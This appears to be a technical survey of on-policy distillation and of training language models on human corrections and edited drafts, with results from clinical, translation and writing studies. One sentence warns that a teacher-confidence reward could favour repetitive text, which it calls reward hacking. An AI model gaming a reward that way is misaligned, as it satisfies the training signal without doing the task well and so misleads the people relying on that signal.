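The repair that takes the least computation is to train on less of each rollout. Zu and colleagues use only the first 20%, and found that student and teacher then agreed more on the remaining 80% as well. In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead track a running average of the KL and stop the rollout once that average stays low. This cut the average rollout from 1,480 tokens to 596, which is more impressive than the accompanying rise in average accuracy from 30.3% to 31.1%. It also worked better than stopping at random or at a fixed length.

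Low KL can also mean that the student is right, so this rule will stop some good rollouts. Students also learn from the later parts of a solution, as the experiments with semi-on-policy distillation showed. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* keeps the whole rollout when the student succeeds and cuts it short only when the student fails. This requires a known right answer, so it loses one of distillation's main advantages over reinforcement learning.

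### Choosing tokens and restoring missing ones

A second group of repairs changes which tokens the student learns from. Yu and colleagues compared several versions on their Qwen3 pair.

| Training | Average score | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 13,500 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 6.9% | 22,400 |
| Only the 60% of positions with the closest agreement | 7.2% | 12,700 |
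| Only the 20% with the largest mismatch | 14.6% | 29,700 |
| The same, with a limit on each penalty | 18.6% | 23,600 |
| Restoring the teacher's missing tokens | 18.3% | 13,900 |
| Limited penalties and restored tokens | 20.3% | 7,300 |

Choosing the positions with the largest mismatch doubled the score but made answers even longer. Limiting the penalties helped because a token's penalty grows without limit as the teacher's probability for it nears zero. In standard distillation, the 1% of tokens with the largest penalties supplied nearly half of the total training signal.

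Restoring missing tokens addresses the weakness of reverse KL described earlier, that a student cannot earn a reward for a token it never writes. Yu and colleagues looked for positions where the teacher's most likely token was not among the student's top 16. The student typically gave that token a probability of about 1 in 5,000, so four rollouts would almost never include it. Their method directly raises the student's probability for the teacher's top 16 tokens at the positions with the largest shortfall, which is a form of forward KL. Zhang, Liao and colleagues also switched to forward KL where the student gave little probability to the teacher's likely tokens, and gained 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics.

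This brings distillation closer to DAgger, but the program needs the teacher's probabilities for many tokens at each position. The benefit also depends on which student and teacher are paired. When the two were already similar, Yu and colleagues' full method beat standard distillation by only one point. The method also assumes that the teacher is right at the positions in question, but in the middle of a loop the teacher would usually produce another repetition.

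*What Shared Prefixes Hide* (2026) hides random parts of the earlier reasoning while the student updates, to reduce the prefix's influence. Liu and colleagues add a reward for tokens after which the teacher is more confident. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score by 2.6 points, but the teacher has to evaluate several alternative tokens at 10% to 25% of positions. Yu and colleagues' results show that teachers become more confident as a text repeats itself, so the reward could also favor repetition, which would be reward hacking in the ordinary sense.

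### Better help from the teacher

The remaining repairs change what the teacher does after a mistake. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* compared letting the teacher continue with going back to before the error in 200 such states. The teacher could usually finish the problem from 65 of them. It rarely could from another 34, but going back worked for those, and the other 101 were unclear. The gap between student and teacher was slightly worse than chance at predicting which choice was better.

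Choosing between the two by trial gave a success rate of 57.8% on a set of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 51.7% for the best alternative. The trials used about three times as many teacher tokens, and the training set had only 30 problems, so it is unclear whether ordinary distillation would have done better with the same amount of computation.

Retraining the teacher, as in *Meet Students Where They Are*, deals with the cause most directly. It improved students by 0.8 to 3.8 points across three pairs of models. In the two pairs with a suitable comparison, it also beat giving the teacher the same amount of reinforcement learning on whole problems. It requires an extra round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That training rewards any continuation that ends in the right answer, whether or not the teacher recovers from a mistake the way a person would.

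## How are human corrections of model drafts turned into training data?

A teacher model can label every token a student model writes, but its labels often get worse as the student's text goes wrong, and they don't come from people. People can instead correct the student's work themselves, one action or one draft at a time.

### Accepting or replacing each action

The closest human counterpart of DAgger is a method ByteDance used to train UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates computers and phones by looking at the screen and then clicking, typing or scrolling (*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, 2025). An annotator carries out a task on a virtual machine. At each decision, the latest version of the model proposes actions along with its reasoning. The annotator accepts a proposal or replaces it with better reasoning and a better action, and the task continues from there.

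The developers' reasoning is the same as DAgger's. They prefer live annotation to correcting recorded runs because the latter reveals a weakness only after the run has failed. They add good runs to the fine-tuning data from earlier rounds, as DAgger does, and regularly update the proposing model and the set of tasks.

They call the resulting data "strictly on-policy", meaning that it reflects the states the current model visits, but this is only partly true because an override replaces the model's proposed action. The wrong click never happens, so the annotator never shows what to do after it. Suppose a model proposes a wrong action at 5% of steps in a 20-step task. Working alone, it would make at least one mistake in 64% of runs. If annotators catch nine out of ten wrong proposals, only about 10% of the annotated runs contain a mistake. DAgger with the learner in full control would let all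 those mistakes happen and collect labels for the states that follow.

An accepted proposal is also a weaker label than an expert's own action, because an annotator may accept an action they find good enough even if they would have chosen a different one.

UI-TARS-2 completed 47.5% of the tasks in OSWorld, a desktop computer benchmark, and 88.2% of those in Online-Mind2Web, which uses real websites. It beat its predecessor on every benchmark with scores for both. On Online-Mind2Web, it had already reached 83.7% after fine-tuning, before the last round of reinforcement learning. But the fine-tuning data also included synthetic examples and runs that the model had completed without help, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the live annotation. They also don't measure how closely the agent's actions resemble those of its annotators.

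*SecAgent* (2026) trains a phone agent using recorded runs. Annotators check each run up to the first wrong action and supply the right one. The developers discard the rest of the run, so each run yields at most one correction and no example of recovering from a mistake.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced human-gated DAgger, a method for teaching a car to drive by collecting human corrections of its mistakes. The learner drives until the person watching judges that the situation is unsafe. The person then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control to the learner. Only the person's actions during the takeover become labels.

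This change was made because human experts steer worse under ordinary DAgger. When the learner is in full control, the expert's steering has no effect on the car, and people need feedback from the car to steer well. When control switches at random between the expert and the learner, the car seems to respond late, and people tend to over-correct. A planning program like the one that labeled Super Mario Bros. has neither problem.

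Kelly and colleagues started with a policy cloned from 10,000 human actions and refined it over five rounds of about 2,000 more actions each. In a test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the policy trained only by cloning left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and the human-gated policy did neither. The human-gated policy's steering angles were also 21% closer to the human driver's than those of DAgger's policy. Because the real-car test used only five arrangements of obstacles, Kelly and colleagues treat its results as a reason for further tests.

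| Method | Does the model's mistake take effect? | Which states get a person's label? |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Yes, when the learner is in control | All |
| Human-gated DAgger | Yes, until the person takes over | Those during a takeover |
| UI-TARS-2 | Only if the annotator accepts it | All, through acceptance or override |
| SecAgent | Yes, but the data omits what follows | All up to the first mistake |

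In a text version of human-gated DAgger, the model might write "7 × 12 = 74" and a person would then continue from there, perhaps with "Wait". The person's continuation would be the training label for a state the model produced.

Such data would depend heavily on who was supervising the model. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each completed 20 tasks on real websites with an agent. Some participants almost never stepped in. Others waited until late in the task and then finished it themselves, so after their first action they were working in states that their own actions had produced. A third group stepped in earlier and soon handed control back, and a fourth took turns with the agent throughout. The lack of an intervention is therefore poor evidence that the agent's action was right.

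People's reasons for stepping in also varied. They corrected errors and broke loops, but they also enforced preferences they had never stated. A participant might ask for toothpaste and think of the brand only when the agent chose the wrong one. The label then depends on a preference that was not in the state. Guo and colleagues used their data to train models to predict when a person will step in, not to copy what the person did.

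Alternatively, the learner can ask for help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that this reduces the expert's effort but depends on how accurately the robot estimates when it needs help.

### One sentence and its edit

With written text, people more often correct a finished draft, so a change to one word can depend on words that come later. For example, an editor might delete a sentence from the first paragraph because the third paragraph makes the same point better. The training data would record only the deletion.

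Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, give a small example from medical notes:

- Draft: "patient takes one aspirin daily"
- Edit: "patient doesn't want to take aspirin"

If each word is one token, the edit has six labels. The model wrote the first, "patient", and the editor kept it. The second, "doesn't", replaces "takes" after a prefix that the model wrote, so it is the kind of correction that DAgger collects. The later labels follow prefixes that the model did not produce here, because those prefixes include the editor's "doesn't". For example, "want" is the label after "patient doesn't".

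Only the first changed word in a draft is strictly a correction in a model-written state, because the model wrote everything before it. Any later change follows a prefix that includes the earlier edits. That prefix may still be almost entirely the model's if the only earlier edit was a comma, but not if the editor rewrote a paragraph.

The edit also doesn't show what to write after "patient takes". In the pencil problem, an editor would change 74 to 84 and fix the numbers that depend on it, so the finished solution would contain no "Wait". A model can learn from this text to avoid the mistake, but not to recover from it.

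### Five ways to learn from the same edit

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the edited text, which raises the probability of each word in it. This is behavior cloning, and it ignores the draft. Most of the words it trains on are also ones the model would have written anyway. In Yao and colleagues' data, clinicians and scribes changed only 6.17% of the tokens when they edited AI-written notes.

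A second method treats the pair as a preference for the edit over the draft. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train on preferences. Its loss compares how much the probability of each whole text has changed since training began:

- Loss = −ln σ(*k* × [ln (new(edit) / old(edit)) − ln (new(draft) / old(draft))])

Here "old" and "new" are the probabilities from the original model and the model in training, *k* sets the strength of the preference, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the edit's probability relative to the draft's. The word "patient" has no effect because it has the same prefix in both texts, so its two terms cancel. After the first change, the prefixes differ and the terms no longer cancel, so DPO lowers the probability of "aspirin" in the draft even though the editor kept that word.

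Yao and colleagues' own method, SALT (sequence alignment (un)likelihood training), avoids this by going word by word. A program aligns the two texts to find which words the editor kept, added or deleted. The loss then depends on the probability *p* that the model gives each word:

- Kept or added word: −ln *p*
- Deleted word: −ln (1 − *p*)

The next table shows the direction in which each method pushes each word.

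| Word | Prefix | Who wrote the prefix? | Fine-tuning | DPO | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "patient" | (none) | – | Up | None | Up |
| **Edit** | | | | | |
| "doesn't" | "patient" | Model | Up | Up | Up |
| "want", "to", "take" | "patient doesn't …" | Model and editor | Up | Up | Up |
| "aspirin" | "patient doesn't want to take" | Model and editor | Up | Up | Up |
| **Draft** | | | | | |
| "takes" | "patient" | Model | None | Down | Down |
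| "one" | "patient takes" | Model | None | Down | Down |
| "aspirin" | "patient takes one" | Model | None | Down | Up |
| "daily" | "patient takes one aspirin" | Model | None | Down | Down |

The last three rows are states the model reached after its mistake, and the editor never considered what should come next in them. SALT lowers the probability of "daily" after "patient takes one aspirin" because the word is missing from the edit, even though it is a natural way to finish the sentence. Scheduled sampling has a similar flaw, since it also applies labels from one text to the prefixes of another.

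SALT improved results when Yao and colleagues trained a T5 model on edits to 70 notes from seven physicians. On other edited notes, the model's summaries scored 58.4 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the edited text, compared with 57.8 for fine-tuning on the edits alone. The SALT summaries contained 5% fewer of the words that editors had deleted, but also 7% fewer of the words they had added. Both methods made the model worse at its original task. Mixing in older data, and using SALT on that data too, fixed this and raised the score on the edited notes to 60.4.

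In a separate test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, SALT scored 39.4, fine-tuning 38.1 and DPO at most 37.9. Yao and colleagues attribute DPO's lower score to the fact that it penalizes the whole draft, even though the editor had kept most of it.

Another experiment used "imitation edits", which treat a summary that someone wrote independently as if it were an edit of the model's draft. These summaries differed from the drafts in 46% of tokens before filtering. Training on them brought small gains, but the writers had never seen the drafts, so the results are weak evidence about training on real human edits.

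A fourth method reduces the edit to one score for the whole draft. This score is the edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. For the aspirin sentence it is five, or 1.0 when divided by the draft's length. A model can learn to predict the edit distance, and reinforcement learning can then train the drafting model to keep it low. Every word counts equally, so changing "confirms chest pain" to "denies chest pain" counts as a single substitution even though it reverses the meaning.

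The last method doesn't change the model's weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) ask GPT-4 to describe the preference behind each substantial edit, such as "bullet points". For a new task, the system looks up preferences from the most similar earlier tasks, combines them and adds them to the prompt. Users can read and correct these descriptions, and developers don't have to fine-tune a separate model for each user or repeat its safety tests. In trials on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user, this method led to less editing than the alternatives. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 first check whether each draft met the simulated user's preferences, because otherwise it edited even drafts that did.

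A written preference suits style edits better than it suits the aspirin edit, which corrects a fact about one patient. Yao and colleagues point out that an edit alone doesn't show whether the user was fixing an error or following personal taste.

### When does each method work?

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare the first, second and fourth of these methods in theory. They assume that users tend to edit towards better texts, and that whatever the draft, a user has at least some probability γ of turning it directly into the best one. They then prove that edited texts are closer to the ideal distribution than the drafts were:

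- Distance of edits from the ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance of drafts from the ideal

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. If the drafts are at 0.5 and γ is 0.3, the edits are at most 0.35 from the ideal. A model that copies the edits perfectly could still be that far away, however many edits it learned from. If users then edited that model's drafts, the distance would shrink again, and after five rounds of editing and training it would be at most about 0.08. This is a reason to return to the expert after each round of training, as DAgger does.

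The "ideal" policy here is the one that best balances keeping user edits small against staying close to the original model. Text that users leave unedited counts as good even if none of them would have written it.

Preference learning doesn't need a large γ, because it can learn from partial improvements, but it does need drafts and edits that cover the kinds of text the trained model might produce. Learning from costs works best when the cost is simple to predict and the original model already produces good texts fairly often.

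To test these predictions, Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. Qwen3 32B simulated the users, each of whom had several hidden preferences. A "strong" user applied all of them in every edit, while a "weak" user applied a random few. The table gives the average editing cost on 200 new tasks, all edited by a strong user. Lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
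|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, fine-tuning helped much more with summaries when the edits came from a strong user. With a weak user, it was barely better than no training. Combining the two losses worked far better for summaries but not for emails. The last row shows a program that tries all three trained models on new tasks and gradually shifts toward the one whose drafts need the least editing. It was never the best option but always came close.

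DPO made summaries worse than no training in one setting. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues cut off repetitive text before measuring the cost. The results were similar when Llama 3.3 70B simulated the user in the final test. But no person made these edits, and the cost-based method was too hard to implement, so its predictions remain untested.

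### Edits in large datasets

Developers also pay people to edit drafts. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators compared two answers to a question about an image and could then correct inaccuracies in the one they preferred. The answers came from a pool of Meta's best recent models, so the model in training would not have produced many of the drafts they edited.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected human edits of 14,461 model answers. Several annotators commented on each answer, and a different annotator edited the answer to address their comments. The researchers left out answers that most annotators had rated perfect, because these could hardly be improved, and answers rated as no help, because these would have needed a complete rewrite. A model trained on edits like these therefore gets no human corrections of its worst drafts.

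The drafts came from many models, and the edits trained a separate model used only for editing. After fine-tuning, it returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments identified clear problems. A likely reason is that people keep most of a draft when they edit, so a model that copies the draft predicts most tokens correctly. The researchers fixed this with reinforcement learning that favored good edits over unchanged drafts and edits that didn't address the comments.

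They then had models comment on and edit new answers, and fine-tuned other models on the results. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 62.4 to 88.8. But the model that wrote the drafts already scored 85.0 by itself, so much of the gain may come from copying a stronger model. All the edits in Llama's fine-tuning data were made by a model that had learned to edit from people.

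### Turning a correction into token labels

Several methods from 2026 join human correction to distillation. In the method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, the teacher is the same model with the user's next message added to its prompt. It rereads the original answer and scores each token:

- Score = ln model(token, with the user's message) − ln model(token, without it)

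This is the sampled-token score from on-policy distillation. Suppose the user responds to the aspirin draft with "No, she doesn't want to take aspirin". The model's probability for "takes" after "patient" might fall from 0.60 to 0.02, which gives a score of −3.4. The probability of "daily" after "patient takes one aspirin" might hardly change, since a sentence that starts this way is still likely to end with "daily".

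Unlike an edit, this method labels every prefix in the draft, including those after the mistake. But the model produces the labels from the person's message, so how well they reflect what the person meant depends on how well the model understood the message.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 50,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the answers were not the student's own. Qwen3 4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers, but got slightly worse at hard mathematical and programming requests. Fine-tuning the same model on the original answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, so the benefit came from the users' reactions, not the answers. When a user changed the subject, the method's scores stayed near zero. The method also adapted well to one person's preferences, though only in tests with simulated users. Kleine Buening and colleagues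 acknowledge that it can't distinguish a fair correction from pressure to behave badly.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge model that decides whether the user's message contains a usable correction and, if so, condenses it into a short hint for the teacher's prompt. When there are several candidate hints, the program picks the one that makes the teacher's most likely tokens overlap most with the student's. A message such as "thanks, looks good" contains no correction but can still earn the answer a reward. With simulated users, the agent adapted to individual preferences in about ten sessions.

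A teacher model can also imitate an editor without human involvement. In *Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026), the teacher's prompt contains a verified solution, the student's wrong attempt and an instruction to correct the attempt with the smallest possible edits. The teacher only scores the student's tokens and never writes the edit itself. Tokens that a light edit would keep should remain probable.

It also matters whether a correction explains the error. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) compared teachers that had the correct solution in their prompt with teachers that also had a critique of the student's mistake. After an error, only a critique made the teacher favor words that begin a self-correction, and the effect was much weaker when the critique quoted the error without explaining it. An edited draft is like the correct solution in this experiment, because it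 contains the right text but not the reason for the change. Asking editors to add a short comment, as the HelpSteer3 project did, might therefore help a teacher model provide the labels for recovery that the edit lacks.

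## Does an edited draft show what the person would have written?

Edited text can be a poor guide to what the editor would have written, though methods that train on human edits treat it as a good label. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons answered common questions about cataract surgery, in some cases by editing a draft from GPT-4o. One draft included advice to wait a week before hair washing. A surgeon who would have said two weeks left the advice unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

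The unchanged draft shows that the surgeon found the advice acceptable, but not what the surgeon would have written unaided. A model trained on it would learn to give advice that this surgeon doesn't give. An edited draft can also keep too much of the model's text, and it can differ from what the doctor would have written with only the information the model had. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient can add facts that nobody could have worked out from the prompt.

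### Why people leave adequate text alone

One reason is effort. The surgeons took 52 seconds on average to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds when they started from a draft. But they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch. The other 110 must have averaged about 21 seconds, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts that the surgeons didn't change.

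Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) quotes a similar judgment from Burdick, who works on a project to streamline messages between doctors and patients. Burdick says small edits are easier than starting afresh, but changing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it. Burdick guesses that a draft helps substantially only when doctors edit less than 30% of it.

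If people change a draft only when the improvement is worth the trouble, their edits show which parts they found unacceptable. The rest of the final text is what the model wrote, even where they would have written something different. Suppose a draft says "one week" where ten surgeons would each have said two, but none objects strongly enough to change it. The training data then contains "one week" ten times, as though the surgeons had agreed on it.

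Further rounds of editing and training wouldn't fix this. Misra and colleagues prove that each round brings a model closer to the ideal, but their proof assumes that users have some chance of turning any draft directly into the best text. If "best" means what the surgeons would write unaided, that chance is close to zero for this draft.

The second reason is the anchoring effect, in which reading a draft shifts the editor's own opinion toward it. A surgeon who reads "one week" may start to think that one week is right. Another of the surgeons said of the drafts, "It changes our mindset." A surgeon who is only saving effort still believes in two weeks, so data collectors can learn that view by asking. An anchored surgeon would give the draft's answer, so they can learn that surgeon's own view only by asking before the surgeon sees the draft.

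The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how close a draft is to human writing. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared a model's summaries of 100 hospital stays with physicians' summaries of the same stays. Editors changed more of the text in the physicians' summaries (44.8%) than in the model's (31.5%).

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, found the same order in a randomized trial with scientific abstracts. Participants who didn't know where an abstract came from edited human-written ones more than AI-generated ones, often because the AI text seemed more readable. When the researchers revealed the source, the difference disappeared, mainly because participants edited the human-written abstracts less. The same text can produce different training data depending on what its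 editor believes about its source.

Editors also differ from one another. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, software drafted 7,545 notes from recordings of medical visits, and editing data were available for 960 of them. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in those 960 notes and left 15% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of that range reflects different specialties, but an unedited note still means something different from a physician who usually changes few words than from one who usually changes most of them.

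### Edited and unaided translations

Translators have corrected machine drafts for much longer than doctors have, and they call the work post-editing. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited translations with unaided ones in three datasets covering five translation directions, such as English to French and Chinese to English. One direction appeared in two datasets, so there are six comparisons. The table shows how the other texts differed from the unaided translations.

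| Measure | Post-edited | Raw machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Variety: different words as a share of all words | 1.2% to 4.8% lower | 2.9% to 10.9% lower |
| Density: nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as a share of all words | 0.5% to 4.3% lower | 0.7% to 5.1% lower |
| Difference in length from the source text | From 38.5% lower to 6.7% higher | 9.1% to 38.5% lower |
| How much more the order of word classes resembles the target language than the source language | 2.0% to 13.8% lower | 3.1% to 33.7% lower |

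Toral concludes that post-edited text is simpler, more normalized (closer to a standard pattern) and more influenced by the source language. Its range of words always fell between those of the machine's draft and the unaided translation. Where the drafts came from the same systems whose output was edited, the editors closed between 30% and 81% of the gap. Neural systems used a narrower range of words than the older statistical ones, and so did the translators who edited their output.

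Two of the datasets have flaws that could produce such differences by themselves. In one, the unaided translators worked from the original Czech, while the machines worked from a translation of it. In the other, professionals did the post-editing but volunteers may have done the unaided work, which could explain the one result on length that went in the opposite direction. In the Chinese news dataset, which has neither flaw, post-edited text was lower on all four measures, by 4.8%, 0.5%, 9.9% and 3.3%.

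These differences are small enough to escape notice. Toral cites a 2017 study of news translated from English into Dutch, in which neither translation students nor a classifier with 55 features could tell post-edited texts from unaided ones. Earlier research had also found that post-edited translations contain no more errors than unaided ones, and sometimes fewer, so an edited translation can be just as correct as what a translator would have written alone and still differ from it.

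In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) recorded how much translators change machine drafts. Eighteen professionals translated English texts into six languages, either from scratch or by editing drafts from Google Translate or an open-source system, mBART-50. The researchers asked for work of publishable quality. Editing Google's drafts was faster than translating from scratch in every language, with median speed gains from 32% for Vietnamese to 119% for Dutch. The translators left about 25% of Google's sentences unchanged in Dutch and Italian, but only about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

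Post-editing can lose wording that a translator would have chosen without a draft, as one sentence from the dataset shows. In the English source, inland waterways "can be a good theme to base a holiday around". An Italian translator working without a draft called them an excellent starting point from which to organize a holiday. The mBART-50 draft had "a good theme", followed by an awkward verb for founding a holiday. The post-editor corrected the verb and kept the theme. The two versions came from different translators and would have differed somewhat anyway, but the second translator had no need to look for another image because the draft already had a usable one.

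All of these systems predate today's language models, whose drafts contain fewer errors that would force an editor to rethink a sentence. The older results may therefore not apply to modern drafts.

### Doctors' replies to patients

*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison for language models. Six radiation oncologists replied to messages from simulated cancer patients, first as they normally would and later by editing GPT-4 drafts. Each physician handled 26 of the 100 cases in both stages.

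The replies physicians wrote unaided averaged 34 words, while the drafts averaged 169 words before editing and 160 after. Other physicians then recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained. The content of the edited replies differed sharply from that of the unaided replies, but not significantly from that of the drafts. Physicians writing unaided more often told the patient to come in or said what the doctor would do next. The drafts contained more education and advice on self-care, and most of this remained after editing.

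If the physicians had used the drafts only to phrase their own assessments, the kinds of advice should have stayed roughly the same. Chen and colleagues therefore suspect that the physicians adopted the model's assessment, although they might also have left harmless advice in a long draft because they didn't bother to cut it. The physicians judged that an unedited draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the case was.

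After editing, the physicians' agreement on the content of their replies also rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of this agreement comes from the draft they all started from, and the variation that disappeared reflected real differences in how these physicians respond to patients. The edited replies would still look like cleaner data to a developer, because different experts give similar answers to the same message.

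The eye surgeons' answers changed similarly, averaging 90 characters when they wrote alone and 335 when they edited a draft. One surgeon said that to a patient who asks about swimming after surgery, "I would simply say 'no'", whereas the model gives the same answer at length. When the surgeons rated each other's answers without knowing how they had been written, they found the edited drafts more accurate, more complete and less harmful. Training on the edited drafts might therefore produce a better assistant than training on what the surgeons wrote alone, but one that answers less like they do.

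In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, an observational study at a hospital, clinicians chose the draft as a template for 58% of messages. When physicians used more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of its words ended up in the final reply. They wrote these replies faster but took longer to read before acting, so the total time hardly changed. Drafts may therefore save typing and thought about phrasing even when they don't save time.

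NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes providers as hesitant to rely on AI-written replies at all, partly because reviewing so many of them takes effort. A dataset of edited drafts leaves out the messages that doctors chose to answer from scratch, which are probably the ones where their replies would have differed most from the model's.

### Whose style does an edited text have?

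In medicine, editors change facts more often than style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 visits and found edits to orders such as lab tests in 40.0%, to symptoms in 30.3%, to prescriptions in 27.3% and to language style in 7.2%. A model trained on edited versions of its own notes would learn the clinicians' corrections to the content but mostly relearn its own style.

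A writer's style might survive less well where the writer cares about it. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of this with 81 participants, who worked on texts such as wedding vows and letters of apology. They wrote some texts alone, and for others they listed the details they wanted, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini and edited it until it sounded like them. A program trained to recognize authors by style then measured how similar the texts were.

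Baumler and colleagues report differences in standard deviations, so that they can be compared.

- Editing moved drafts towards the participant's own style by 0.55, and away from the style of AI text by 0.41.
- The edited texts were still closer to AI text than to the participant's unaided writing, by 1.43.
- The edited texts of different people resembled each other more than their unaided texts did, by 1.42.

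The edits reflected personal style, moving each text more towards its editor's style than towards other people's, but not enough to overcome the influence of the starting draft. Yet participants rated the edited texts as no less representative of their style than the ones they had written alone. They were satisfied with texts they would not have written. The same difference between being satisfied with a text and writing it separated one week from two in the surgeon's case.

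Professional editing may go further. Baumler and colleagues cite 2025 research in which experts removed clichés and awkward phrasing from AI text and added missing detail, and creative-writing experts preferred the result. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites another 2025 study, with about 6,500 expert-edited texts, in which the editing made AI text harder to detect. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the wedding-vow results, since editing lowered AI-detector scores in that experiment too. An edited text can differ enough from typical AI writing to escape detection and still not be close to what its editor would have written.

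Detectors also don't reliably show whether a person or a model wrote a text. Kirichenko had four families of models write Russian texts on the same tasks with different instructions, and scored the texts for machine-likeness in four ways. Models wrote all the texts, but changing the instructions moved three of the scores in one direction and the fourth in the other. A more direct test is to compare a person's edited text with the same person's unaided writing, as Baumler and colleagues did.

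Evidence from the reverse case, in which language models edit human drafts, gives some support to the idea that the first draft largely determines the style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) covered eight models and five kinds of text. Measures of style that easily identified fully AI-written text were much less effective at distinguishing the edited drafts from human writing.

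### When the editor knows more than the model

Some edits rely on information the model didn't have. A doctor might add a lab result that arrived after the visit, or something a nurse mentioned in the corridor. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) calls an edit ungrounded if the model's inputs don't support it, though such an edit may be accurate.

They estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. The notes came from 30,000 real medical encounters in the United States, and a commercial product that listens to the visit drafted them. An AI tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and one researcher checked 20 encounters by hand and confirmed 80%. Multiplying the two figures gives 45.6%. With only 20 checks, the confirmed share could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, which would put the estimate between 32% and 54%. The problem is common even at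 the low end of that range, and any ungrounded edits that the tagger missed would raise the estimate.

Training on these edits teaches a model to invent facts. Suppose 100 patients have visits that sound identical on the recording. Forty had a blood test that nobody mentioned, and their doctors add the result to the draft, writing "potassium normal" for 30 patients and "potassium high" for ten. The other 60 notes contain no potassium result.

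Fine-tuning trains the model to match the probabilities in the data, given its input. Since the input is the same for all 100 patients, the best it can do is add a result to 40% of notes and make a quarter of those results high. If it then writes notes for 100 similar patients, about 24 of its 40 results will go to people who never had the test. The other 16 will go to people who did, but only about ten of those will match the true result. About three quarters of the results are therefore false, even though the model matches the editors' frequencies exactly, and more data of the same kind would not help.

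A doctor who had only the recording would leave potassium out or write that they had no result, rather than guess. The edited notes never show this, because no editor was limited to the recording.

### Filtering out what the model could not know

Jeong and colleagues tested whether removing ungrounded edits solves the problem. Real edited notes are not public, so they built a semi-synthetic dataset from 5,821 hospital stays in MIMIC-III, a database of patient records. Three small models drafted a summary of each stay from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written, so the added facts were real, but no person edited the drafts.

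GPT-5.5 also labeled each edit as grounded or ungrounded, and as a general improvement or a personal preference. To filter the data, a program reversed the unwanted edits and kept the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned the three models. The next table shows the results without filtering. The first measure is the overlap of medical terms with the clinician's summary (0 to 1), and the second is accuracy given the earlier notes (1 to 5).

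| Model | Overlap before | Overlap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

After training, all three models wrote summaries that overlapped more with a clinician's but were less faithful to the records. A developer who measured only overlap would have judged the training successful. When trained without the ungrounded edits, the models kept much of the gain in overlap and lost little or no accuracy.

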